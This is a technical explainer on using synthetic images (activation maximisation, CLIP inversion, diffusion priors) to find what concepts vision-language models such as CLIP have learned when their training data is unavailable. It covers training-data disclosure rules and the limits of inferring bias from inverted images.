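# Using synthetic images to find out what concepts a vision-language model has learned when its training data is unavailable

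## Vision-language models and their closed training data

A vision-language model is a neural network that learns from images and text together. People use these models to search photo collections, sort pictures into categories, write captions and answer questions about pictures. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is among the most widely studied. It scores how well an image fits a text. It was trained on 400 million captioned images and learned many concepts that nobody had listed in advance, such as comic-book heroes.

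Anyone who builds on such a model has reason to ask which concepts it learned. Many image generators use CLIP's text encoder, so an association in CLIP, say between nurses and women, can appear in the images they produce. Outsiders usually can't check which training images the model responds to, because the developer never published them. Researchers have therefore turned to synthetic images, which come from an optimisation procedure, a generative model or rendering software instead of a camera. They show these images to the model under study (the target model) and measure its response.

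### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, a text encoder does the same for a caption, and a final step brings both lists to the same length. Each resulting list is an embedding. Since pictures and captions now have embeddings of the same kind, one can compare a picture with a sentence directly, and the measure for this is cosine similarity:

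cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Training works on batches of N image-caption pairs:

1. The encoders compute embeddings for all N images and all N captions, and scale each embedding to length 1.
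2. The procedure computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption, N × N scores in all, of which N belong to true pairs.
3. For each image i it computes a penalty, −log( exp(s_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij/τ) ), where s_ij is the similarity of image i and caption j, and τ is a "temperature" that the model learns along with everything else. The penalty is small when the true caption scores well above the other captions.
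4. It computes the same penalty for each caption across all the images, averages the two, and adjusts both encoders to bring the average down.

The contrastive loss raises the similarity of matching image-caption pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

CLIP's training objective roughly indicates what the model is likely to learn. An image's embedding must contain enough information to distinguish its true caption from the others in the batch. Things that captions often mention, such as names, places, moods and words printed on a sign, help with this much more than visual details that captions usually leave out.

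After training, CLIP can classify pictures without further examples. The user writes the candidate labels as text and picks the one whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet benchmark without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate cones. Similarities between a picture and a text are therefore closer to zero than similarities between two pictures, so it is hard to judge how good a match is from a single raw score without comparing it with others.

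A generative vision-language model takes an image, usually with a written prompt, and produces a text reply one word or word-piece at a time. For CLIP, OpenAI first tried a similar approach, training a network to predict the exact words of an image's caption, but dropped it because it took too much compute. Radford and colleagues report that this network learned to recognise ImageNet's classes three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted only which words occur in the caption, in any order. Switching the simpler network to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient. Generative models have since become the most common commercial kind, and researchers often study two of them, LLaVA and InstructBLIP.

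For studying concepts, the practical difference is that CLIP outputs a number that a change in the image can raise or lower, while a generative model outputs text that depends on the prompt as well as the image. Researchers with access to the generative model can still measure its internal activity. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) sorts neurons in such models into visual, text and multimodal ones, according to whether they respond to pieces of the image, pieces of the text or both. *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023) uses 1,000 images from a public collection of Flickr photographs to locate multimodal neurons in LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and finds them mostly in the higher layers.

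### Units, activations and concepts

A unit is any part of a model whose response a researcher can measure: a single neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter across the image) or a direction in an embedding. The unit's activation is the size of its response to one input. A concept is a property people can name, such as "striped" or "nurse", that the model responds to consistently. Bhalla and colleagues use a narrower definition that limits a concept to one or two words, like "coffee" or "birthday party". This makes concepts easy to count and compare but excludes anything that takes a sentence to describe.

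According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), neuron 244 in one version of CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, sketches of him, spiders and the written word "spider". Here the neuron is the unit, the strength of its response to each of these is its activation, and the concept is roughly "Spider-Man". A person has to name the concept because the pictures have very little in common visually. Earlier work on CLIP also found units for "death" and "music" that respond to pictures with no visual likeness to each other.

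The usual way of naming a unit's concept takes four steps:

1. Run every image in a large collection through the model.
2. Record the unit's activation on each image.
3. Sort the images by activation and keep the highest few, the unit's top-activating images.
4. Look at them and name what they share.

The training set is the best place to find images that activate a unit, because the unit was learned from that data and a rare concept may hardly occur anywhere else. Naming the unit from the images is still a guess. Nine photographs of firefighters fit "firefighter", but they also fit "helmet", "uniform" and "emergency", and the photographs alone are not enough to determine which name is right. Bhalla and colleagues write that existing methods for naming units depend on ready-made lists of labelled concepts, labelling by hand or resource-intensive searches through data, and they consider the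 resulting names unreliable.

### Why the training images are out of reach

For OpenAI's CLIP, the procedure fails at the first step because nobody outside the company has the images. The *Model Card* for CLIP states that OpenAI "will not be releasing the dataset". However, OpenAI has disclosed some of how it built the dataset. Radford and colleagues searched for image-text pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query, with an average of 800. The queries were all words that occur at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, plus common word pairs, article titles and some dictionary entries. The model card adds that the pairs came from crawling "a handful of websites" and from existing datasets such as YFCC100M, a collection of Flickr images, and that they over-represent richer countries and younger, male internet users.

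The recipe for CLIP is public, but its training images are not. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024), in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?*, write that little is known about what the dataset contains. Examining the model can occasionally provide clues. *Multimodal datasets* describes a CLIP neuron whose best-matching texts are pornographic phrases, and treats it as an indirect glimpse of the closed training set. This is decent evidence that the set included such material, but it doesn't show how much or which images.

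Public datasets can also be withdrawn or changed. LAION-5B, from the German non-profit LAION, was the largest when it appeared. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes 5.85 billion image-text pairs, which LAION selected from a web crawl by keeping pairs that an existing CLIP model scored as a good match. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset contained 1,008 links to known or likely child sexual abuse material, and on 19 December LAION (2023) announced that it was taking its datasets down. There was no official copy for a little over eight months, until LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) had removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and tens of millions of other entries that its filters scored as likely to be unsafe, leaving about 5.5 billion pairs. Researchers have to state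 their affiliation and accept conditions to get this version, which differs slightly from the data that earlier models learned from.

LAION-5B also consists of web addresses and captions, not pictures, and web addresses go dead. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that nobody can fully reproduce the dataset for this reason. In 2023, *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* put the share of dead LAION-5B links at about 10%. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count for DataComp, another public collection of links. Of the 371.8 million addresses tried by 3 April 2026, 76.1% could be fetched. Some servers refused the request (6.5%), some no longer had the file (6.4%), and in 2.9% of cases the domain name no longer resolved. The two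 figures come from different collections, so they don't measure how fast links decay, but a researcher who rebuilds such a dataset today should expect many images to be missing. Some old addresses may also now lead to different pictures, which LAION can detect because it computed digital fingerprints of the original images in early 2023.

These datasets are also slow to process because of their size. At a thousand images a second, one pass over 400 million images would take under five days, and one over 5.85 billion about 68 days, not including downloading and storage. LAION published search indices that find the images nearest to a given query. These help when the unit is a direction in the same embedding that the index uses, but not when it is a neuron deep inside the network or part of another model, because the index doesn't record those activations.

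### What developers disclose in 2026

Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the template, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". Enforcement began on 2 August 2026 for new models. For models released before 2 August 2025, it starts in August 2027, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025), and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales.

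Developers were slow to comply. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) complained that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had been released with only very brief descriptions of their data. By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, had found 39 summaries. Its public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, and the group believes another 46 models need a summary but lack one. On 29 August, the Commission's AI Office formally requested information from more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

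AIAL grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 gets C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro gets C+ and C. The top grades go to small, open developers such as the French company Pleias. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) explains the low marks. The template calls for the web domains a developer crawled, but no provider had named specific sites. Most mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, without saying which of its many dated versions they used. Some wrote only that they "may" have applied a particular filter.

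Even a perfect summary of the training data would be only a modest help in naming units. Researchers can name a unit by ranking images by how strongly they activate it, but a summary doesn't contain the images. At best, it names a public dataset and its version, so a researcher can download that part of the training data. The tracker has no entry for CLIP, so what is known about its 400 million image-text pairs is still what OpenAI wrote in 2021.

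### Access to data, weights and outputs

The terms "open" and "closed" are imprecise because a model can be open in one respect and closed in another. LAION classes CLIP as a closed model, alongside GPT and Claude, because OpenAI did not release CLIP's training data. Yet anyone can download CLIP itself, and Hugging Face, which hosts it, counted more than 23 million downloads of one version in a single month.

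Access to the training data means having the images, or at least working links to them, and it allows the four-step procedure above. Access to the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, lets a researcher run the model on their own machine and read the activation of any unit. It also lets them compute gradients, which measure how much a small change in each pixel of an image would raise or lower a chosen activation. Kazemi and colleagues needed gradients for inversion, the search for an image whose embedding matches a chosen text. With access only to outputs, a researcher sends in an image and gets back what the provider chooses to return, usually text.

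| Models | Training images | Weights and gradients | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP models (open versions of CLIP) trained on LAION or DataComp | as links, some of them dead | yes | yes |
| OpenAI's CLIP | no | yes | yes |
| Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 (generative, open weights) | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro | no | no | yes |

Downloadable models usually come with their weights but not their training data, so a researcher can measure every unit in the network but can't see the images it was trained on. Outsiders can't observe the units of the commercial models in the last row. They can still submit any image and record the answer, but their findings about concepts describe only the model's behaviour, not what produces it inside the model.

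## Why generated images can replace the training set, and what they cannot replace

Anyone with the weights of a model such as CLIP can compute a unit's activation on any image, including one that nobody has ever photographed. Write f(x) for the activation on image x. The usual way of naming a unit looks through a collection D for the image with the highest activation:

x* = argmax f(x), for x in D

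Here "argmax" means the image at which f is largest. Generating an image replaces the collection with the set of all possible images:

x* = argmax f(x), for all x

The second formula contains no training set, so solving it requires only the model, which is the main argument for using synthetic images. The second search covers all possible images, including the training images, so its highest activation is at least as high as that of the first search.

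Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced this search in 2009 under the name activation maximization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) compares it to a method from neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at a certain angle. They didn't need a record of what the cat had seen before.

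Generated images can show traces of the data a unit was trained on. Nguyen and colleagues describe a classifier trained on photographs with their colour channels in the wrong order. The images generated for its units had the same wrong colours.

A search over all possible images can also separate things that usually occur together in photographs. When the same researchers searched for images that a captioning model would describe as a bird sitting on a branch, they got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the model's caption still included a bird. The top-activating images from a collection where birds and branches always appear together couldn't have revealed this.

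### The image prior

Searching all possible images for the highest activation usually produces noise. One such search, on an image classifier's "bell pepper" output, produced a fine-grained pattern that the classifier labelled "bell pepper" but no person would recognise. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, explain why CLIP has the same problem. CLIP reduces the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image to an embedding of 512 numbers. Many different images, some natural-looking and others like noise, therefore have nearly the same embedding and get about the same score, so f alone gives no reason to prefer the natural ones.

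A vision-language model can even represent a word more like random noise than like photographs of what the word names. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal representations of the words "apple" and "orange" in Gemma 3 4B, a generative model with 34 layers, with those of 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of random noise. In roughly layers 15 to 22, both words were closer to the noise than to the photographs. In the earlier and later layers, each word was closer to photographs of its own fruit than to photographs of the other.

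To name a concept, a researcher would rather see the images that typically trigger the unit. Let p(x) be the probability of image x in the training data, and let t be the activation above which the unit counts as triggered. The images that trigger it follow p, restricted to those above the threshold:

p(x | f(x) > t) = p(x) / P(f(x) > t) if f(x) > t, and 0 otherwise

P(f(x) > t) is the share of training images above the threshold. The weights supply f but not p, so every method has to put its own assumption about which images are plausible, q, in place of p. This assumption is the image prior. Methods that search for an image usually combine it with the activation:

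x* = argmax [ f(x) + λ log q(x) ]

The number λ sets how much plausibility counts relative to activation. At λ = 0, only the activation matters.

*Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) derived a version of this formula for classifiers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an image x given a label y is proportional to p(x) × p(y | x), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. If f(x) is log p(y | x), q is p and λ is 1, the formula finds the most probable image for that label. Nguyen and colleagues reported that weighting the two terms separately worked better in practice. For a unit inside the network, f isn't the logarithm of a probability, so λ has no correct value and the researcher has to choose one. Different choices can give different pictures of the same unit.

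| Image prior | log q(x), up to a constant | Source of the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 for every image | all images count as equally likely |
| smoothness penalty | −TV(x), where TV (total variation) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels | a rule that a person wrote |
| diffusion model | no simple formula, but the model indicates which changes raise log q | the images the diffusion model learned from |
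| photograph collection D | 0 for images in D, −∞ for all others | whoever chose the photographs |

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from images in small steps. It can serve as a prior because removing noise makes an image more plausible. Nguyen and colleagues used a simpler denoiser in this way. If a denoiser trained to remove noise of variance σ² turns x into R(x), then (R(x) − x)/σ² approximates the gradient of log p(x), where p is the distribution of the denoiser's training images.

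Searching a photograph collection D is a special case of the same formula. Every image outside D scores −∞, so the highest-scoring image is the one in D with the highest activation. A substitute dataset (real photographs used in place of the target model's training images) is therefore also an image prior, but q matches p only when D is the training set itself.

A smoothness penalty assumes very little about images, so most of what appears in the result comes from the target model, but the result can be hard to interpret. Images made this way for "bell pepper" often contain several pieces of pepper scattered across the frame. The classifier may never have learned the whole shape, or changing pixels one by one may produce fragments more easily than whole objects. Fort and Whitaker use a different hand-written prior, which builds the image from layers at many resolutions and produces recognisable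 scenes from CLIP without a trained generator.

A diffusion model may draw whole objects even when the target model provides little guidance. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) used one to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of three classifiers. When the diffusion model received the activations with their positions in the image, the classifier's top label for the original was among its top five for the reconstruction in 87% to 95% of cases. When it received only averages over the whole image, the figure fell to between 42% and 47%, but the researchers still rated the image quality as acceptable. A realistic picture is therefore weak evidence that the generator has captured what the target model represents.

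When two models produce different images, the cause may be the prior rather than a difference in what they learned. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), which used a trained generator as the prior, reports that the generator didn't work equally well for networks of different designs.

A prior can also prevent a search from finding a concept the model has learned, by making images of it too improbable. Wybitul and colleagues tried more than 100 concepts on Gemma 3 and got almost no recognisable images for famous people or nationalities. They point out that this doesn't prove the model lacks those concepts, since the search may have failed or the prior may have been too restrictive. Kazemi and colleagues did get recognisable pictures of celebrities from CLIP, but they used a different model and prior, so their result doesn't explain the one on Gemma 3.

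### Rare concepts in other photograph collections

A photograph collection never returns noise, and many researchers use one when they can't get the training set. But it can only return what it contains. Suppose that one image in ten million shows a certain concept. The expected number of examples is the size of the collection times this rate:

- 400,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 40 in a training set the size of CLIP's
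- 50,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.005 in a collection of 50,000 photographs, the size of ImageNet's validation set

The smaller collection has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing even one example. A researcher would need 90 million photographs to expect nine examples, enough for the usual grid of top-activating images.

The rate is invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes that both collections are random samples from the same source. ImageNet isn't a random sample, because its makers chose images by category. A specialised mushroom collection could easily include hundreds of pictures of a mushroom that is rare on the web.

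A rate this low is plausible for CLIP. OpenAI's dataset averages 800 pairs per search query, or one in every 500,000 pairs, and the invented concept has a twentieth as many. Even at the average rate, a random sample of 50,000 images would be expected to contain only 0.1 examples of a given query.

Another web collection may not help much either. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) counted how often ImageNet's categories occur in LAION-400M and several similar datasets. The counts were extremely uneven, and the imbalance was similar across the datasets. A concept that is rare in one is therefore likely to be rare in the others, so a substitute would have to be very large or chosen with the concept in mind.

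The model may also have learned its rarest concepts poorly. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found that performance on a concept improves by roughly the same amount each time the concept's frequency in the training data increases tenfold. The concepts most likely to be missing from a substitute dataset are also those on which the model tends to do worst, so losing them matters somewhat less.

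The ranking procedure doesn't show when a collection lacks the right images, because it still returns the highest-scoring photographs and a person can still find something they share. In *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026), for example, one neuron was initially labelled "pool table", but generated images of weightlifting activated it more strongly. The method starts with ImageNet's labels, then uses a language model to suggest further concepts and a text-to-image generator to draw them. On average, 25% of the concepts it found were missing from the ready-made lists. The paper tests the method on image classifiers and on DINOv3, a vision model whose training images aren't public, but not on CLIP.

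### What "data-free" means

A method is data-free if it needs none of the target model's training data. Most data-free methods still depend on other data through the tools they use. Image generators are trained on pictures, captioning models on pictures with descriptions, and text encoders on text, often paired with images. What the tools learned from this data can affect the result.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) describes its method for explaining image classifiers as "fully data-free" and says it requires only the trained model. This is right in the narrow sense that the method uses neither the classifier's training images nor any labels, but it does use four other trained components. BERT, a language model, fills in the words of a prompt. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, Stable Diffusion draws the picture, and a vision-language model writes the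 explanation.

This matters even more if CLIP is the model being studied. If a generator has inherited an association between nurses and women from CLIP's text encoder, it may draw women for any prompt containing "nurse". If a CLIP unit responds strongly to these pictures, a researcher can't conclude from the women in them that the unit links nurses with women. A generator with a different text encoder wouldn't inherit the association from CLIP, though its training pictures may contain the same one.

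A stricter approach avoids images altogether. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) read concepts directly from the weights of CLIP's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of an image. They split each head's weight matrix into separate directions and describe each direction as a combination of a few text concepts, such as "green", "mint green" and "grass green". They argue that methods based on activations inherit the biases of the images used to produce the activations. Their method uses CLIP's text encoder, so it needs no second model, but it still needs a list of concepts to choose from, and it produces words rather than a picture.

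| Method | What it needs from the target model | What it brings from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Kazemi and colleagues | gradients | smoothness and brightness penalties, random changes to the image; a second CLIP model to sort the results |
| Wybitul and colleagues | gradients | a hand-written image prior, 100 comparison words; GPT-5 to judge the results |
| Gentile and colleagues | weights | a list of text concepts |
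| Zaigrajew and colleagues | activations | ImageNet photographs and labels, a text-to-image generator, a language model |
| Carnemolla and colleagues | gradients | BERT, CLIP's text encoder, Stable Diffusion, a vision-language model |
| Neukirch and colleagues | activations | a diffusion model, further training on ImageNet |

Readers therefore learn little from the label "data-free" about which outside assumptions a study relies on. They can learn more by checking which tools produced the images and which named or judged them. In the first two studies in the table, for example, an outside model affects only the interpretation of the images.

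### What the model alone cannot reveal

The share of training images that trigger a unit is P(f(x) > t), which depends on p as well as f, so counting how often something appears in generated images doesn't recover it. Kazemi and colleagues generated 100 images from CLIP for the prompt "A successful student in university", and a second CLIP model classified 98% of them as showing a man. Men could still have made up either 55% or 95% of the students in CLIP's training photographs, because if pictures of men score even slightly higher for this prompt, a search for the highest score may produce a man almost every time. The researchers also caution that biases found this way don't necessarily appear when people use CLIP for other purposes.

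The model's accuracy isn't a reliable guide to frequency either. Wen and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how common a category was in the training data and how accurately CLIP recognised it. The number of images that CLIP assigned to a category was almost unrelated to its frequency. The logarithmic trend in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* suggests that accuracy is somewhat related to frequency, but a trend across many concepts isn't precise enough to estimate how common any one of them was.

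Generated images also tend to be extreme examples. For the prompt "an interested person", CLIP inversion produced a face with enlarged ears, presumably because ears suggest listening. The real photographs that most strongly activate a unit have a milder form of this problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that the nine training photographs that most activated a classifier's "cardoon" unit (a cardoon is a thistle-like plant) were much more alike than random photographs from the same category. Adding noise during the search and using a better prior made the generated images more varied, but how closely they resemble ordinary examples still depends on how close q is to p.

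Researchers also cannot use f to identify the training images behind a concept. Training adds up a huge number of small changes to the weights, and the finished model stores only the total. Generated images can at most hint at the kind of material involved. Kazemi and colleagues found that inverting OpenAI's CLIP with some celebrities' names produced many sexually explicit images. The number was notably lower for a model trained on LAION-2B and higher again for one trained on LAION-400M, which suggests that the training data influences what inversion produces. Researchers can search LAION's datasets for photographs that might be responsible, but they cannot search OpenAI's.

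## Making images by optimising pixels

The most direct way to generate an image is to treat every pixel as an adjustable number and change the pixels until the target model responds strongly. The model's weights stay fixed, whereas training adjusts them to fit a set of images.

Kazemi and colleagues did this with CLIP, mostly with a version called ViT-B/16. Their method takes a written prompt p and searches for the image x that makes the following expression as large as possible:

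(1/b) Σ_i cos( V(A_i(x)), T(p) ) − α TV(x) − β ‖x‖₁

V is CLIP's image encoder and T is its text encoder. A_1 to A_b are b random alterations of the image, such as tilting it. The first term is the average similarity between the altered copies and the prompt. The other two terms are penalties, and α and β set their strength. The alterations and penalties together act as the image prior.

### The inversion procedure

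1. The text encoder computes the embedding of the prompt, which stays the same throughout.
2. The search starts from a 64 × 64 image of random noise.
3. At each step, the program makes b copies of the image and alters each one differently. It rotates the copy by up to 30 degrees, shifts it by up to a tenth of its width and height, rescales it to between 0.7 and 1.2 times its size, and varies its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Half the time, it also adds noise.
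4. The image encoder embeds the copies, and the program averages their cosine similarities with the prompt.
5. The program subtracts the penalties, computes how each pixel affects the total, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it.
6. The image grows to 128 × 128 after 900 steps and to 224 × 224 after 1,800. The search stops after 3,400.

An experiment by Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) shows why the alterations and penalties are needed. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, they used neither, starting from a slightly noisy grey image and simply maximising its similarity with a prompt. With ordinary CLIP models, they got mainly noise.

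The search can raise the score through changes that people hardly notice. In *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space*, Asperti (2026) found that human and AI-generated paintings largely separate along the directions in which their CLIP embeddings vary most. He then optimised the pixels of AI-generated paintings to move them along the main direction, while capping how much any pixel could change. One painting moved from 0.03 to 0.43, although no pixel changed by more than 4.4% of the full brightness range. The search also included a smoothness penalty, so such a penalty alone doesn't ensure that the optimiser produces something visible.

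The random alterations make such hidden patterns less useful. A faint pattern that depends on exact pixel positions tends to lose its effect when the image tilts or shifts, but a picture of a bird remains recognisable. Averaging over several copies means the image has to match the prompt under many alterations at once.

TV(x), or total variation, is the smoothness penalty. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which reconstructs photographs from a network's internal activations, defines it as the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, the squared differences add up to 3, but in the row 0, 0, 1, 1 they add up to only 1 because there is a single edge. The penalty therefore discourages speckle but still allows the outline of an object.

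The L1 penalty, β‖x‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of all the pixels, scaled by β. It pulls each value towards zero, so extreme values tend to remain only where they improve the match enough to outweigh the penalty.

Starting with a small image limits how much fine detail the search can use. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, compared with 150,528 at full size, so the search has to establish the overall layout before it can add texture.

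Fort and Whitaker tested a similar set of techniques by adding them in stages. Optimising the pixels directly gave noise-like patterns. Adding random shifts and noise, and averaging over three CLIP models, produced some structure but not a coherent picture. The result looked like a natural scene when they also built the image from layers at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224. Their search takes 100 steps and adjusts all the layers at once instead of gradually enlarging the image. This is a visual comparison on an example, so it supports the general explanation but doesn't measure how much each technique contributes.

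The best settings depend on the model. *If you can describe it, they can see it* (2024) uses inverted images to teach CLIP rare concepts and applies a similar procedure to ViLT, another vision-language model. The random rotations, shifts and rescaling made ViLT's images noisy, so the researchers had to turn them off. Fort and Whitaker found that some CLIP models were particularly bad at producing images, for no obvious reason.

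One can also change the model instead of the prior. Croce and colleagues further trained the image encoders of CLIP models on ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the small pixel change that moved the embedding furthest, then adjusted the encoder to keep the changed photograph's embedding close to the original model's embedding of the unchanged photograph. Simple optimisation on the resulting "robust" models produced recognisable paintings and public figures. Adding averaging over altered copies meant ordinary CLIP could produce meaningful images too, but those from the robust models were clearly better.

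The clearer pictures show what a modified version of CLIP responds to, and the modification used real photographs. The extra training is designed to preserve CLIP's embeddings, so the two models probably share most of their concepts, but anyone studying the original CLIP would still need to check whether it also has any surprising association found in the robust model.

### Findings from inverted prompts

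In 2024, Kazemi and colleagues reported that inversion could combine concepts that rarely occur together. They mostly studied a CLIP model that OpenAI had released in 2021. The prompt "panda mad scientist mixing sparkling chemicals" produced a matching picture, and other CLIP versions also blended concepts. Some images showed conventions from photography, such as the blurred jumper in the image for "A person jumping in a park".

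CLIP was much worse at representing who does what to whom. For "A big dog chasing a small kitten", the search produced a big kitten chasing a small dog. One picture is weak evidence, because a model that ignored word order would presumably produce the correct arrangement some of the time. But it agrees with earlier tests by Yamada and colleagues, which didn't involve generating images. When they showed CLIP a yellow lemon next to a purple eggplant and asked for the colour of the lemon, CLIP chose purple. They also found that shuffling the words of a sentence hardly changed its score.

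This makes the blended images less impressive than they look. A picture could score well by containing a panda, a laboratory coat and some chemicals, even if CLIP doesn't represent the panda as mixing the chemicals. Fort and Whitaker argue that their images show an understanding of composition, citing well-arranged scenes of a volcanic eruption in Iceland and of Cambridge on a winter night. But these prompts mean much the same with their words in any order, so they don't test the ability that was missing in the example of the dog and the kitten.

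An inverted image can also contain things not obviously connected to the prompt. An automatic safety filter flagged sexual imagery in three runs with the prompt "A beautiful landscape". Kazemi and colleagues compared the prompt's embedding with those of 11,913 words. The 20 nearest were harmless, such as "scenic" and "mountains", but the words nearest to the inverted image's embedding included several obscene ones. An image can thus score well on a prompt even when the words nearest to its embedding differ from those nearest to the prompt's.

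The researchers suggest that more training data leads to better inversions. They compared CLIP models that had the same type of image encoder but were trained on 400 million, 15 million or 12 million image-text pairs. The models trained on the two smaller datasets produced poor images. The datasets also differ in content, so size may not be the only cause.

Later work has confirmed that optimisation can turn CLIP's response to a text into a recognisable picture. Croce and colleagues did this mainly with models trained on LAION-2B, and Fort and Whitaker with one OpenAI model and two open ones. Neither exactly repeated the earlier methods. Fort and Whitaker averaged the three models, so a detail in their pictures can't be attributed to any single model. They also added a negative prompt, "Optical Character Recognition", because the requested content otherwise tended to appear in the image as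 words. This makes a better picture, but hides the fact that CLIP also responds to written text.

### Why 98 men out of 100 does not measure a preference

The gender results come from the same procedure. Kazemi and colleagues inverted each of ten prompts 100 times, starting from different noise each time. A second CLIP model, ViT-B/32, then classified every image as showing a man or a woman.

| Prompt (shortened) | Images classified as women, out of 100 |
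|---|---|
| thief, dangerous person, criminal | 4 |
| person with a low-paying job | 3 |
| person with a high-paying job | 4 |
| successful student in university | 2 |
| nurse | 100 |
| kindergarten teacher | 100 |
| midwife | 100 |
| firefighter | 1 |
| construction worker | 1 |
| mechanic | 3 |

The classifier had only two options, so it had to label ambiguous figures as one or the other. It may also share some of the first model's associations. If it links students with men, it could classify an ambiguous face as a man because of the books around it. When the prompts specified a gender, as in "a male nurse", the classifier agreed with the prompt for at least 98 images out of 100. This indicates that it can classify clear cases, but doesn't test how it handles ambiguous ones.

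The student result may arise because CLIP treats a person of unspecified gender as a man in many contexts. A specific link between success and men is less likely, because people with low-paying jobs were classified as men 97 times, and people with high-paying jobs and criminals 96 times each. The method doesn't produce men for every prompt, since all the nurses, kindergarten teachers and midwives were classified as women.

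The counts for all ten prompts in the table are also close to one extreme or the other. If the counts measured the strength of CLIP's associations, we would expect at least some moderate values among such different prompts. Optimisation is a simple explanation for why there are none.

Suppose the best picture of a male student has a similarity of 0.301 with the prompt, and the best picture of a female student has a similarity of 0.300. A search that always finds the best match would return a male student every time. It would do the same if the male student's picture had a similarity of 0.350, even though the gap would be 50 times as large.

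A method that chose between the two pictures in proportion to their scores would behave differently. With the exp(s/τ) weighting from CLIP's training loss, and τ set to 0.01, the two pairs give:

- 0.301 and 0.300: 52.5% men and 47.5% women
- 0.350 and 0.300: 99.3% men and 0.7% women

Optimisation gives the same answer in both cases because it keeps only the winner. It amplifies a slight preference into a nearly unanimous result.

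Real searches don't always find the best match. Each one starts from its own noise and may stop at an image that no small change would improve, even if a better one exists. The two images classified as women may simply be a result of their starting noise. Different penalties, alterations or step sizes could also change how many images are classified as women, even if CLIP stayed the same.

The 98% is therefore some evidence that CLIP favours men when the prompt is a successful student, since nearly all the searches ended in images that the second model classified as men. It doesn't measure how strong that preference is, or the share of men in CLIP's training photographs. To estimate the strength, a researcher would have to compare CLIP's scores for pictures of men and women that are otherwise alike. The later inversion studies focus on image quality, so these gender counts still rest on one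 experiment.

### Feature visualization of single units

The same search can be applied to a single unit by maximising the unit's activation f(x) instead of the similarity. This is called activation maximisation, or feature visualisation. It needs no prompt, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the concept in advance.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used pixel optimisation to study the final convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, mainly in a mid-sized version called RN50x4. Many of the neurons were multimodal, meaning they responded to a subject in photographs, in drawings and as a written word in the image. For example, one neuron responded to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

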